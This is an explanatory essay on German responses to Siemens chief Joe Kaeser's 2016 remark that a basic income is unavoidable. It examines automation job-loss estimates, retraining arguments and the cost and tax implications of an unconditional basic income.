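# German responses to Joe Kaeser's claim that a basic income is unavoidable

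## What Kaeser said and the argument his critics answered

In November 2016 Joe Kaeser, chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, said that digital change would leave some people unable to keep up, and that "a kind of basic income" would therefore be unavoidable. A basic income, as its German campaigners use the term, is a regular payment from the state to every individual, enough to live on, with no means test and no duty to work. German economists, employers, unions and politicians mostly rejected Kaeser's conclusion, but for different reasons. Some doubted that automation would destroy much work. Others objected to the cost, or thought cash was the wrong thing to offer people who had lost their jobs. Some were responding to a group of executives who made similar claims, and many addressed the general argument that digitalisation makes a basic income necessary, without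 mentioning Kaeser.

### The remark and the clarification

Kaeser made the remark in Berlin at the economic summit of the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which reported it on 20 November under the headline that the Siemens chief was arguing for a basic income. Smolenski, Mohr and Bothfeld (2018) quote him in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, a paper for the metalworkers' union IG Metall. He said some people would foreseeably be left behind because they "simply can no longer keep up with the speed of the world". Nobody could wait for them, he said, because Germany and Europe would then lose out. Society therefore had to make sure "that people are provided for", and those people had to be able to see that "there is someone there who helps me". He concluded that a kind of basic income would be "completely unavoidable".

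In that passage Kaeser does not say how large the payment would be, whether it would go to everybody or only to the people who had fallen behind, or where the money would come from.

On 22 November the Siemens press office wrote on Twitter that Kaeser was not demanding an unconditional basic income. In a report for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that supports unconditional basic income, McFarland (2016) understood him to mean that the state must offset the hardship of people whose jobs suffer from technological progress, but may attach conditions to the help.

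Kaeser's speeches before and after the remark suggest that this was not a retreat after bad headlines. A month before the remark, in his Hamburg lecture *Führen im digitalen Zeitalter*, Kaeser (2016) acknowledged that many people feared an algorithm or a robot would take over their work, and said that every level of society should benefit from digitalisation. In the same lecture, which did not mention basic income, he said that effort had to be rewarded again and complained that hard-working people who create jobs must defend earning a little more than those who call for the state to step in.

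In his February 2017 speech to shareholders, *Annual Shareholders’ Meeting of Siemens AG*, Kaeser (2017) called for a "Social Market Economy 2.0", a digital-age update of Germany's post-war combination of free markets and social protection. He said society should be an advocate for the weakest, but should also "provide support and make demands", set its conditions and apply them rigorously. The phrase echoes *Fördern und Fordern*, the motto of the German labour market reforms of the early 2000s, which tied unemployment benefits to the search for work. Kaeser's use of it suggests that he did not want to pay everybody without asking for anything in return.

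### Basic income and basic security

Proposals for an unconditional basic income vary widely, but Smolenski and colleagues find a common core. The state pays each person a flat sum, whatever their income or wealth, and whether or not they are willing to work, look for work or do anything else in return. The entitlement is individual, so a partner's income makes no difference. The sum is supposed to be enough to live on, but the proposed amounts range from less than the existing minimum benefit to more than €1,000 a month.

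That existing benefit is basic security (*Grundsicherung*), Germany's means-tested minimum for people who cannot support themselves. Germans knew it as Hartz IV in 2016 and as Bürgergeld from 2023. In 2018, according to Smolenski and colleagues, the standard rate was €416 a month, or about €730 on average including housing costs.

Suppose a machine operator loses her job to automation and her unemployment insurance has run out. She has savings, and her husband works full time. Under basic security, the job centre counts his wages towards the needs of both, along with her savings above a protected amount. If his wages cover the two of them, she gets nothing. If he also lost his job and the savings ran down, the job centre would begin to pay, and it would expect her to look for work.

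Under an unconditional basic income of €1,000 a month, she would receive the money from the start. So would her husband, who has lost nothing, though higher taxes on his wages might well take back some or all of it. Nobody would ask about the savings or job applications.

If she has no savings and no husband, both basic security and basic income pay her. The sums may differ, but the main difference is what the job centre can demand of her. Kaeser's words would suit either system, since in both she is provided for and someone is there who helps. If she lives on her husband's wages, it is harder to say whether she is "provided for". Basic security assumes that she is, basic income assumes that she is not, and Kaeser's remark does not settle the question.

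Other schemes fall in between. *Digitale Dividende* (Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies, 2016), a briefing on technology and society for the German parliament, describes the negative income tax, an idea of the American economist Milton Friedman. When a person's income falls below a set minimum, the tax office makes up the difference without otherwise testing need. The Free Democrats, Germany's market-liberal party, adapted the idea but put back the tests of need and of inability to work. Either scheme could count as "a kind of basic income".

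Kaeser was making a prediction, which is a reason to doubt that he meant only a means-tested minimum with duties attached. Germany already had that in 2016, in the form of basic security. Presumably he had in mind something more generous, or at least more reassuring, that would still come with conditions, but neither his remark nor his clarification describes it.

### Why the remark drew attention

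The clarification did little to change how people understood the remark. A day later, IG Metall's news site for Siemens employees still presented Kaeser's words as a judgement on unconditional basic income (IG Metall, *Archiv der Meldungen*, 2016). The Süddeutsche Zeitung followed its report with a week-long series on the subject. One article returned to Götz Werner, the founder of the drugstore chain dm, who had long wanted to pay everyone €1,000 a month. Ronald Heinrich of Bündnis Grundeinkommen, a party devoted to basic income, told BIEN that Kaeser's remarks were a "tipping point" in German media coverage. Heinrich had good reason to hope this was true, but a week of articles in a leading national newspaper was more coverage than the idea usually got.

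Kaeser was the third prominent executive within a year to speak this way about a basic income. In December 2015 Timotheus Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, told the weekly Die Zeit that a basic income could give people security in an economy transformed by digitalisation, and that taxes on the profits of big internet firms could pay for it. In January 2016 Bernd Leukert, a board member of the software company SAP, recommended a basic income in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung but did not discuss how to fund it. According to BIEN's summary of the interview, Leukert feared that society would split into a wealthy minority and a majority whose pay was threatened by digitalisation.

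Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies, writing between those interviews and Kaeser's remark, called the link between basic income and digitalisation new. Their own history of the idea makes that doubtful, since it includes the American writer Robert Theobald's 1960s proposal for a basic income as an answer to automation. The newer development, which they also noted, was that technology managers and rather conservative economists were taking up the idea. In Switzerland, however, 76.9 per cent of those voting in a June 2016 referendum had rejected a basic income.

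Kaeser also spoke as the head of a company that sells automation machinery. In the same speech to shareholders, he called Siemens the world's number one in automation and put its revenue from software and digital services at about €4.3 billion for the 2016 financial year, some 12 per cent more than the year before. He knew what factories were buying, and he was asking society to look after people whom his customers might no longer need. Smolenski and colleagues, introducing his remark, point out that Siemens had recently announced heavy job cuts in some divisions despite high profits.

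### The argument in five premises

Kaeser's critics attacked different steps of his argument, so the steps are listed below. He did not state two of the premises, but his conclusion does not follow without them.

1. Digital change leaves some people behind.
2. (Unstated.) New work or retraining will not restore their livelihood.
3. Society must provide for them.
4. Only a kind of basic income does so.
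5. (Unstated.) It can be funded without shrinking the work that pays for it.

If all five hold, a kind of basic income is unavoidable.

Premise 1 is more modest than much of the debate around it, because Kaeser spoke only of "some" people. He did not predict mass technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. Total employment could rise even if a 58-year-old fitter in a small town never again found a job that paid close to the old wage. So a forecast of stable employment addresses the fear of mass unemployment but does not quite answer Kaeser's claim.

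Kaeser's own evidence for the premise was mostly about companies. In Hamburg he told the story of EWSD, a digital telephone exchange that Siemens introduced in 1980. It made Siemens the world market leader in less than a decade. At the end of the 1980s, some young men from Silicon Valley came to Munich looking for an investor in telephone calls over the internet, and Siemens's experts sent them away. Their start-up became Cisco. Siemens eventually had to give up a business that had brought in more than a quarter of its revenue, and many people lost their jobs. The story shows how fast a technology can ruin a strong business. It is weaker evidence about automation, because those workers lost their jobs to a competitor's product and not to a machine that did their tasks. It also doesn't include what happened to them afterwards.

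Premise 2 covers this point. If the fitter can retrain as a robot technician, the case for a permanent income largely falls away. Kaeser came closest to stating the premise when he said that nobody could wait for those who fell behind, which suggests that he did not expect all of them to catch up. Yet he told shareholders that Siemens was spending around €500 million a year on training and further education, and teaching electrical engineers robotics and service technicians how to analyse operating data digitally, so he can hardly have thought retraining was futile. The premise is plausible only for people whom retraining fails, and the case for a basic income then depends heavily on how many of them there are.

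Premise 3 is a moral claim, and German law already accepts a version of it by providing basic security. Premise 4 is the first problem. Kaeser did not say that a basic income was the only remedy, but his argument requires it, because a basic income is not unavoidable if another remedy would work. How hard the premise is to defend depends on what kind of basic income he meant. If he meant an unconditional payment to everyone, he would have to show that a better means-tested benefit, longer unemployment insurance or publicly funded jobs would not be enough. If he meant help with conditions, he would have much less to prove, but his proposal would also be much closer to what Germany already had.

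The same goes for premise 5. A payment confined to the people left behind would cost far less than one to every resident of Germany. The premise concerns behaviour as well as budgets, because taxes fund a basic income, and if the payment or the taxes lead people to work less, there is less to tax. Of the three executives, Höttges at least named a source of revenue.

Die Zeit presented Höttges as a supporter of paying everybody unconditionally, so objections to unconditional payments apply to him. They apply to Kaeser's position, as his press office explained it, only if no conditional scheme can properly be called a basic income.

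### What Kaeser said afterwards

In his later statements, Kaeser still said that many people would lose their jobs to digital change, but he was more hopeful about retraining and less sure about basic income.

Scott (2017) interviewed Kaeser for Reuters in September 2017, the day after the nationalist Alternative for Germany made large gains in the German election. In the resulting article, *Siemens CEO says globalism is the best response to German election*, Kaeser said that millions would lose their jobs as companies made greater use of the internet, even as new jobs appeared. He said young workers "will be fine" but was concerned about older workers without the right skills, who he said needed retraining. In Fox Business' *Nationalist Gains in German Election a Defeat for German Elites*, he also demanded that the next government invest in education, above all in the continuing education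 of people already at work.

He set out his view most fully in January 2018, in his World Economic Forum article *The world is changing. Here's how companies must adapt* (2018). He wrote that the new industrial revolution would eliminate millions of jobs and create millions, and that government and business had to train people for them together. He asked who would fill the new jobs if workers did not keep learning. This is nearly the reverse of premise 2, because it treats skills, not work, as scarce. Basic income, which he had called completely unavoidable fourteen months earlier, now appears further down as one of the "tough questions" that leaders should have the courage to address: "Do we need a guaranteed basic income?" Another is whether to tax software and robots, which at least touches on premise 5.

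He applied the same thinking to cuts at Siemens. Presseportal reported that at a reception in Davos he spoke of giving 3,000 people a future through retraining. In July 2018 he warned that workforces around the world would shrink unless workers learned new skills, according to The Guardian's *Businesses must address impact of next industrial revolution, says Siemens boss* (2018). His warning implies that training could prevent the loss of livelihoods.

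By the autumn Kaeser was talking chiefly about social division. He told a business conference in Toronto that the "societal divide" was the biggest single challenge for company leaders. Jenkins (2018), in *Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser*, reports that he urged them to act without waiting for governments, whereas in 2016 he had put the duty on society. On whether politics helped, he said "Absolutely not." dpa's *Siemens CEO* (2018) reports that in Berlin two weeks later he described the homelessness around Silicon Valley and the trouble that people with "a completely normal job" had in finding a home near Munich. These people have work, or could have it, but cannot afford to live near it. In Berlin, Siemens's answer was to build housing alongside the research facilities on its site.

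Kaeser kept warning about jobs. In remarks that Just Auto took from Bloomberg, he said that if German carmakers failed to manage the change to electric and automated vehicles, there would still be cars in the streets, but "they'll be burning". In June 2019 he predicted in Axios' *The days of the conglomerate are dead* (2019) that hundreds of thousands or even millions of jobs would vanish as conglomerates had to abandon their traditional business model. He gave new technology and geopolitics as the reasons.

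## Whether automation would end jobs

When Kaeser made his remark, newspapers had been reporting that computers could soon take over almost half of all jobs. Most German labour economists thought this fear was exaggerated, and the country's employers called the end of work a myth. The economists were mostly responding to the general argument that digitalisation would leave too little work for everyone, not to Kaeser, but their evidence is relevant to his first two premises, that digital change leaves some people behind and that new work or retraining will not restore their livelihood.

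### Where the 47 per cent came from

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They started from a US government database that describes the skills and tasks of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

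They had 702 occupations to rate, so they needed a rule for the rest. They chose nine variables for the kinds of work they expected to be hard to automate. Some describe handling things (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces) and some creativity (originality, fine arts). The others describe dealing with people: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. An algorithm learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the labels varied with these variables. It then gave every occupation a score, *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles the ones with a 1, and converted the score into a probability:

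*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Frey and Osborne counted every occupation above 70 per cent as high-risk, and these occupations made up 47 per cent of employment. Another 19 per cent of employment was at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk.

When they trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations, it predicted the labels of the other half well. This shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that the judgements were right.

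Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and gave only a loose time frame of "perhaps a decade or two". But they also called these jobs "at risk", and many readers took the figure for a forecast. Even Smolenski and colleagues, who disputed that work would end, wrote that up to 47 per cent of US jobs could be lost by 2035.

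### Why Germany got both 42 and 12 per cent

The German labour ministry commissioned the ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, to apply Frey and Osborne's study to Germany. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015), in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, first matched American occupations to German ones and gave each German worker the automation probability of the matching American occupation. This put 42 per cent of German workers in high-risk occupations. The matching is rough, because one German occupation can correspond to several American ones. Economists at the bank ING-DiBa also started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and German occupational statistics, but arrived at 59 per cent, or 18.3 million of the 30.9 million jobs they considered.

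Bonin and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everybody in an occupation does the same work. They used an OECD survey in which German and American workers reported what they do in their jobs. They estimated from the American answers how the probability of automation varied with a worker's tasks, and applied the result to the German answers. By this method, only 12 per cent of German jobs and 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

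For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation. Suppose one clerk enters invoices all day, while another spends most of her week explaining the accounts to department heads and training new staff. If the estimate is made by occupation, both have a probability of 98 per cent and count towards the 42 per cent. If it is based on each clerk's tasks, the first may well stay above 70 per cent, but the second clerk's talking and teaching lower her probability, and she leaves the high-risk group if it falls below 70 per cent. In the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), economists who had used the task method for the OECD wrote that most people in this profession do work that would be costly to automate, such as face-to-face work.

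The machines are equally capable in both calculations, and only the description of the work has changed.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, found that an average of 9 per cent of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, with 6 per cent in Korea and 12 per cent in Austria. Frey, in *Automation and the future of work*, later compared that figure with his own estimate of 47 per cent and a newer OECD estimate of 14 per cent. The newer study put a further 32 per cent of jobs at a risk of between 50 and 70 per cent, so the share of jobs counted as at risk depends heavily on the threshold used.

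The task method is more realistic about what people do at work, but the 12 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Bonin and colleagues found no clear link in their data between workers' tasks and the probabilities. They explained that people in supposedly risky and supposedly safe occupations do many of the same things, which is a fair point against Frey and Osborne. But a weak statistical link also makes predictions cluster in the middle, so few workers come out above 70 per cent, whatever machines can do. The method also starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it corrects their view of jobs but not their view of technology.

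Both figures describe automation potential, the share of jobs that technology could take over. Employers may not use the technology. In *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, a paper for the Bonn labour institute IZA, Südekum (2018) gives the example of cooks, whom Frey and Osborne put at 96 per cent. Prototypes of robot cooks exist, but restaurants and canteens still employ people, perhaps because the robots cost too much. Südekum also cites work by Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes, who found no sign that employment had fared worse in the more automatable German occupations than in others between 2013 and 2016. Three years is a short period, but the finding suggests that automation potential alone predicts little about employment.

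### The forecast for 2025

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, tried to estimate how many jobs technology creates as well as how many it removes. Wolter, Mönnig and colleagues (2015), in *Industrie 4.0 und die Folgen für Arbeitsmarkt und Wirtschaft*, modelled the spread of digitally networked production. In their scenario, shrinking industries, mostly in manufacturing, would have about 200,000 fewer jobs by 2025 and growing industries about 140,000 more, a net loss of 60,000.

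These totals miss changes within an industry. If carmakers drop 1,000 machine operators and hire 1,000 software developers, the count by industry does not change. When Wolter and colleagues counted each occupation in each industry separately, they got about 490,000 jobs lost and 430,000 gained. A later IAB scenario extended the analysis from industry to the whole economy. Weber (2023) reports in *Digitalisierung und Regulierung am Arbeitsmarkt* that, in this scenario, about 1.5 million jobs disappear by 2025 and about as many appear elsewhere.

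The number of people working in Germany rose from about 43 million in 2015 to about 46 million in 2025, so any forecast that automation would eliminate nearly half of all jobs within the decade was wrong. But the increase does not show that the IAB was right, or that digitalisation created three million jobs. The IAB's projected loss of 60,000 jobs was relative to a reference scenario in which Germany digitalised less. It was therefore compatible with rising or falling employment, and nobody can observe what employment would have been in that scenario.

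Much of the growth had other causes. Wolter and colleagues had assumed net immigration of about 200,000 people a year and noted that the actual number was already higher. In 2015, net immigration was more than a million. More women and older people were also working.

Their scenario also relied on favourable assumptions, including that German firms would digitalise early and that customers at home and abroad would want the new products. Without the extra demand, the net loss rose to about 100,000 jobs. If Germany fell behind other countries, they warned, production would fall and unemployment would rise. On this view, the danger to jobs came from too little digitalisation. Kaeser would probably have agreed, since he too had said that Germany could not afford to wait.

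### Robots, wages and young workers

Südekum had evidence about a technology already in use, industrial robots. He and his colleagues studied their effects in Germany between 1994 and 2014, using data from robot manufacturers on how many robots each industry had installed. They examined how employment, wages and individual careers developed where firms used more robots. Germany suited the study because it already had about two industrial robots per thousand workers in 1994, roughly four times as many as the United States, and that number almost quadrupled by 2014.

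Over twenty years, German industry installed about 131,000 robots. Each replaced slightly more than two manufacturing jobs, for a total loss of about 275,000 full-time jobs. But employment outside manufacturing, especially in business services, grew enough to make up for the loss.

The robots did not lead to layoffs either. People in industries with many robots were no more likely to lose their jobs, and some retrained and moved into maintenance or sales at the same firm. But firms created fewer jobs for young people, who went elsewhere, and the firms' workforces grew older. Layoff statistics did not record this drop in hiring.

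As robots spread, university graduates earned more, especially in research and management, while workers with vocational training, who make up nearly three-quarters of employees, had moderate losses in pay. Südekum suspects that unions and works councils accepted lower wages in return for secure jobs. Productivity and profits rose faster than average wages.

Südekum concluded that inequality and stagnant wages for middle earners were the real problem, and that digitalisation would not cause mass unemployment. He argues that when machines make production cheaper, prices fall and customers may buy more, so firms need more workers. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon went from 1,400 warehouse robots to 45,000 and tripled its staff. Even if demand for labour falls, he argues, wages will fall too, making workers more attractive to employers. He therefore prefers pay that rises with productivity, better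 training and employee ownership to a basic income. He says advocates of a basic income often assume an "end of work" that is not happening.

The robot study is good evidence about robots in Germany, but weaker evidence about other technologies or robots elsewhere. The think tank interface describes a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that found strong negative effects on wages and employment in local labour markets where firms had installed many robots between 1990 and 2007. The difference suggests that Germany's milder experience was partly due to its institutions.

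The argument about wages also has a problem, at least as a reply to Kaeser. Südekum concedes that some people may stop working if wages fall below what they are willing to accept. Economists would not call them involuntarily unemployed, but they would still lose their livelihood.

### A shortage of skills

Thomas Sattelberger, a former board member of Deutsche Telekom and Continental, replied to the executives in a column for the business monthly manager magazin. Sattelberger (2017) was dismayed that German business leaders "from Siemens via Telekom to SAP" now supported an unconditional basic income. He did not name Kaeser, but his readers would have known that "Siemens" referred to him.

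Sattelberger's main argument was that over the next decade Germany, unlike the United States, would lose more jobs through its shrinking workforce than through robots. He gave no figures, but Südekum later cited a projection that the German labour force would fall from about 45 million to under 40 million by 2060. No one has to be dismissed when a machine takes over a retired worker's job. Sattelberger thought this gave Germany ten years to move people out of routine work and into more demanding jobs in technology, education, health, the arts and management. He said there was plenty of work and the problem was "under-qualified people", not "over-intelligent machines".

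Those ten years are almost over, and so far employment has grown, because immigration and later retirement more than made up for the people who left the workforce. The demographic relief therefore came more slowly than Sattelberger expected. His separate point about skills partly supports Kaeser. If skills are scarce, vacancies are of little use to people who lack them. A hospital that cannot find nurses will not hire a 58-year-old fitter instead. Sattelberger and Kaeser both saw people who could not keep up with the change, but they disagreed about whether training could help them in time.

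Weber, who works at the IAB and co-wrote its 2015 study, makes the fuller case for training. He argues that the labour market will still be able to distribute income, so the state should help people stay in it instead of paying everyone a basic income. In a survey of employers, he and a colleague found that digitalising firms either dismissed no more people than other firms or offset the extra dismissals by hiring more. Firms that had digitalised their internal processes were also more likely to give up looking for staff because they could not find any.

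Weber acknowledges that the change will be difficult. In the later IAB scenario, demand falls by about 770,000 jobs in the middle of the labour market, where people typically have vocational training, and rises by about 800,000 in complex and highly complex work. The people who need training are therefore often well into their careers. Weber criticises earlier German rules that allowed a person support only once every four years, and only if structural change threatened their job. He calls it illusory to expect people with families to start an apprenticeship paying a few hundred euros a month after twenty years at work. He wants grants for second careers that cover what people need in mid-life. He also wants support for learning to begin straight after the first qualification, because people who have been away from education for a long time find it hardest to return.

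This answers Kaeser better than any figure for total jobs, because it deals with the people who might be left behind. But it works only if the grants are large enough and the courses lead to jobs. Otherwise, premise 2 will be true of many people for whom it could have been false.

### What a stable total leaves open

Kaeser spoke only of "some" people, so he could be right even if the total number of jobs stayed the same. Hardly anyone would need his basic income if everyone who lost one of the 490,000 jobs in the 2015 IAB scenario moved into a new one, but hundreds of thousands might if the new jobs went mainly to graduates and immigrants.

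Südekum writes that prophecies of machines impoverishing workers have never come true. His example is William Lee, who invented a knitting frame in the sixteenth century and had to leave England after Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared the machine would turn her subjects into beggars. Hilmar Schneider, the head of the IZA, likewise said that new jobs had so far always balanced the ones that vanished (IZA (2017)). But Südekum also warns against relying on this record. He cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to farm horses, which had long been steadily employed before steam engines and tractors made them redundant.

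Artificial intelligence makes the older estimates harder to use. In 2013 Frey and Osborne noted that no program had yet convinced the judges of a well-known competition that it was human, and they expected creative and social work to be safe for a decade or two. Language models now hold long conversations and write prose and software. They can help with or do some of the work that protected the second bookkeeper in the task method, such as explaining accounts and preparing training material. The 12 per cent estimate, like the 47 per cent one, therefore reflects the time when it was made.

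The people at risk may also have changed. Bonin and colleagues calculated an average automation probability of 80 per cent for Germans with no more than a primary education and 18 per cent for those with a doctorate. By 2023 Weber was citing research that AI would affect highly skilled jobs much more than earlier technologies had. He expected skilled people to use AI in their work, as they had done with earlier technologies. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2020) also did not foresee an end to work, despite deep structural change, but they wrote before language models came into general use.

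German employment has hardly grown since 2023, when AI models were spreading quickly. But the economy was also stagnating and a large generation was starting to retire, so the flat total is weak evidence for or against an effect from AI. Hiring figures are probably better evidence. If offices respond to AI as factories responded to robots, they will keep their experienced staff and take on fewer beginners. Few people would be laid off, and most of the harm would fall on people looking for their first job. Kaeser expected the opposite in 2017, when he was worried about older workers and not the young.

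## What a basic income would cost and whether people would still work

Premise 5 is that Germany could fund the basic income Kaeser called unavoidable without reducing the work that pays for it. Raddatz (2019), in *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen*, a study for the pro-market foundation Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, names Kaeser and Höttges and complains that such executives offered fragments of an idea without discussing the details or the problems of carrying it out. The critics calculated the cost themselves, nearly always for an unconditional payment to everybody, the most expensive version Kaeser could have meant.

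### The critics' sum

The usual starting point is €1,000 a month for each of Germany's 82.5 million inhabitants:

€1,000 × 12 × 82.5 million = €990 billion a year

Gerhard Bäcker, a social policy researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen, compared this with Germany's public finances in 2016. The payment alone would cost more than that year's total tax revenue (€705 billion) or total social spending, including pensions and health insurance (€918 billion), according to figures reported by Smolenski and colleagues.

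A basic income would make some existing benefits unnecessary. Bäcker assumed the version that left-wing supporters want, in which pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance all continue. The state could then save only on support such as basic security, child benefit and housing benefit, which cost €176 billion. But that total also includes services, such as youth welfare and help with finding work. If the state kept those, it would save about €90 billion and need another €900 billion or so in taxes. The existing €705 billion in taxes already pays for schools, police, roads and everything else, so it could not fund the basic income. Bäcker concluded that if the money came from income tax, tax and social contributions together would take as much as 70 per cent of earnings.

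Krämer (2018), in *Grundeinkommen*, arrived at 78 per cent. Krämer, an economist at the services union ver.di, started from 83 million people and €996 billion. He deducted €92 billion for benefits and €4 billion for administration, which left about €900 billion. Doubling every existing tax on profits and income from wealth would, on paper, bring in €160 billion. He spread the remaining €740 billion over all wages (€1,311 billion) and all pensions and similar benefits (€387 billion):

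740 / (1,311 + 387) ≈ 0.44

Every euro of wages and pensions, from the first, would therefore bear an additional tax of 44 per cent. Tax and contributions already took 34 per cent of gross wages on average, hence the 78 per cent. If the state used VAT instead, the rate would have to rise to something like 150 per cent. (Smolenski and colleagues repeat Krämer's sum but subtract the €90 billion saving again, which reduces the gap to €650 billion. He had already deducted it.)

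Workers would lose less than a burden of 78 per cent suggests, because they would also receive the payment. An employee who earns €3,000 a month and pays the average 34 per cent now keeps €1,980. Under Krämer's assumptions she would keep €660 of her wages and receive €1,000, which would leave her with €1,660, or €320 less than now. If she had a child, the child's €1,000 would more than make up for this loss, even without child benefit. An employee who earns €2,000 a month would gain €120.

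The 78 per cent rate matters more when she next decides how much to work. If she earned another €100, she would keep €22 of it, compared with about €66 now. Krämer's calculation also assumes that everyone would keep working and declaring their income as before, and he didn't believe they would.

### The employers' figures

The employers' confederation BDA (2020) also called an unconditional basic income unaffordable, in a position paper that addressed the argument from digitalisation without naming Kaeser. Unlike the unions' economists, it assumed that all cash benefits would end, including pensions and unemployment benefit, so the state would save far more. The BDA argued that the cost would still be much greater than the savings, because people who could support themselves would get the payment too.

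Its figures came from the Council of Economic Experts, the independent panel that advises the German government. In its 2007/08 report the Council tested the solidarity citizens' income proposed by Dieter Althaus, then premier of Thuringia. An adult with little or no income would get €600 a month, plus €200 towards health insurance. The state would tax earnings at 50 per cent and deduct the tax from the payment, so the two would cancel out at earnings of €1,600 a month. People earning more than that would get €400 a month and pay tax at 25 per cent, so the payment and tax would again cancel out at €1,600. Employers would pay a 12 per cent tax on their wage bill to fund higher benefits for old people.

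The Council estimated that the scheme would cost €478 billion a year, including €359 billion for the citizens' income and health premium. Revenue and savings on other benefits would cover €232 billion, leaving a gap of €246 billion in the first round, or €227 billion after counting long-term effects. To fund the scheme, the state would have to raise income tax to 61 per cent and the payroll tax to 21 per cent.

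The €246 billion gap is a poor measure of what a basic income costs, because Althaus combined his basic income with a large tax cut. Schneider (2017), who opposes the idea, makes this point in *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen*. The gap also shrinks in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with the BDA's warning that people would work less. However, simulations at Schneider's institute, the IZA, attributed nearly half of the total effect to changes in behaviour. The 61 per cent rate is a better guide, since it is for a scheme that covers its own costs, and the payment was fairly modest.

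### What Straubhaar's net cost leaves out

Thomas Straubhaar, an economist at the University of Hamburg, thinks the important question is whether a person ends up paying more in tax than they received, rather than how large the gross sum is. In *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen* (2018), a booklet he wrote with the economist Georg Cremer, who argues the other side, Straubhaar explains that paying everybody and taxing most of it back is only a way to simplify the administration.

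His example has a payment of €1,000 a month and a flat tax of 50 per cent on all other income, with no allowances. For monthly earnings *y*,

net tax = 0.5*y* − €1,000

which is zero when *y* is €2,000.

| Monthly earnings | Tax at 50 per cent | Tax minus payment | Income after tax and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | −€1,000 | €1,000 |
| €2,000 | €1,000 | €0 | €2,000 |
| €5,000 | €2,500 | €1,500 | €3,500 |
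| €10,000 | €5,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |

In Straubhaar's example, everyone is taxed at the same rate, but high earners pay a larger share of their earnings once the basic income is deducted from their tax. A cleaner earning €2,000 owes nothing, a branch manager earning €5,000 owes 30 per cent and a professor earning €10,000 owes 40 per cent.

This is a good answer to anyone alarmed by the €990 billion. The critics' sum includes €12,000 a year each for the cleaner, who pays the same amount in tax, and the professor, who pays five times as much. Only people earning less than €2,000 a month cost the others anything, and someone earning €1,000 costs them €500 a month rather than the full €1,000.

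A 50 per cent tax might not be enough. German national income in 2016 was about €2.3 trillion, so taxing all of it at that rate would raise €1,150 billion and leave €160 billion after the basic income was paid. On Krämer's figures, taxes on wages and profits, together with the social contributions of the self-employed, raised about €380 billion that year. Unless the state also cut benefits, it would therefore have about €220 billion a year less for everything else.

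Straubhaar wants a basic income to replace the statutory pension, unemployment benefit, social assistance, housing benefit and child benefit, and workers would stop paying social contributions. But somebody who has paid into the pension system for forty years would not accept €1,000 a month in place of a larger pension, and probably would not have to. Krämer points out that the constitution protects such entitlements much as it protects property. He expects a transition of at least forty years, during which the state would have to pay the old claims alongside the basic income.

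Some supporters of a basic income also disliked Straubhaar's model. Blaschke (2017), in *Radikal gerecht?*, calculated that €1,000 a month could be less than basic security in Frankfurt and Munich, where a single person could already get €409 plus up to €600 or €700 for housing. Straubhaar left the treatment of health insurance open, suggesting a larger payment, vouchers or a state health service. Blaschke put the cost of existing health cover at about €250 per person a month, which would raise the payment to €1,250. With a 50 per cent tax, the break-even income would then be €2,500. The payments would total about €1,240 billion a year, more than half of the 2016 national income, so the tax could no longer cover even the payments themselves.

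Counting only the net cost does not lower the marginal rate, the share of each additional euro that a person loses in tax, contributions and withdrawn benefits. The cleaner pays no tax on balance, but if she earns another €100, she keeps only €50. This would still be an improvement for people on basic security. Straubhaar notes that under the existing rules, somebody who moves from benefits into work can lose 80 or 90 cents of an additional euro. He accepts that a high basic income needs high tax rates and that these make work less attractive.

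Bach and Hamburg (2023) tested both the net cost and the tax rate more fully in *Simulationsanalysen zur Finanzierbarkeit des bedingungslosen Grundeinkommens*. They work at the Berlin economic research institute DIW, and the study was commissioned by Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that raises donations to give people basic incomes. The association wanted a basic income of €1,200 a month for adults and half that for children. Bach and Hamburg used survey data on German households to calculate what each household would gain or lose in 2022.

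The payments would total €1,105 billion. Pensions would continue, though pensioners would pay full tax on them, while basic security, child benefit, parental benefit and unemployment insurance would end. After these savings, the remaining cost would be €1,000 billion, or 26 per cent of GDP. A flat income tax of 50 per cent, a much higher carbon price and fewer VAT reductions would still leave a gap of nearly €200 billion. Closing it would require raising the income tax rate to 60.5 per cent or the standard rate of VAT from 19 to 35 per cent.

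With the 60.5 per cent tax, only €157 billion moved between households. More than two-thirds of the population gained. Net incomes in the poorest tenth rose by 63 per cent on average, and those in the richest tenth fell by 21 per cent.

Straubhaar was therefore right that the gross sum greatly exaggerates what people would lose. But the tax rates were nearly as high as the critics had feared. Employees would still pay pension and health contributions. If those took €18 of an additional €100, and the tax took 60.5 per cent of the other €82, the employee would keep about €32, so the marginal rate would be about 68 per cent, close to Bäcker's 70. Bach and Hamburg assumed that everybody would work as much as before.

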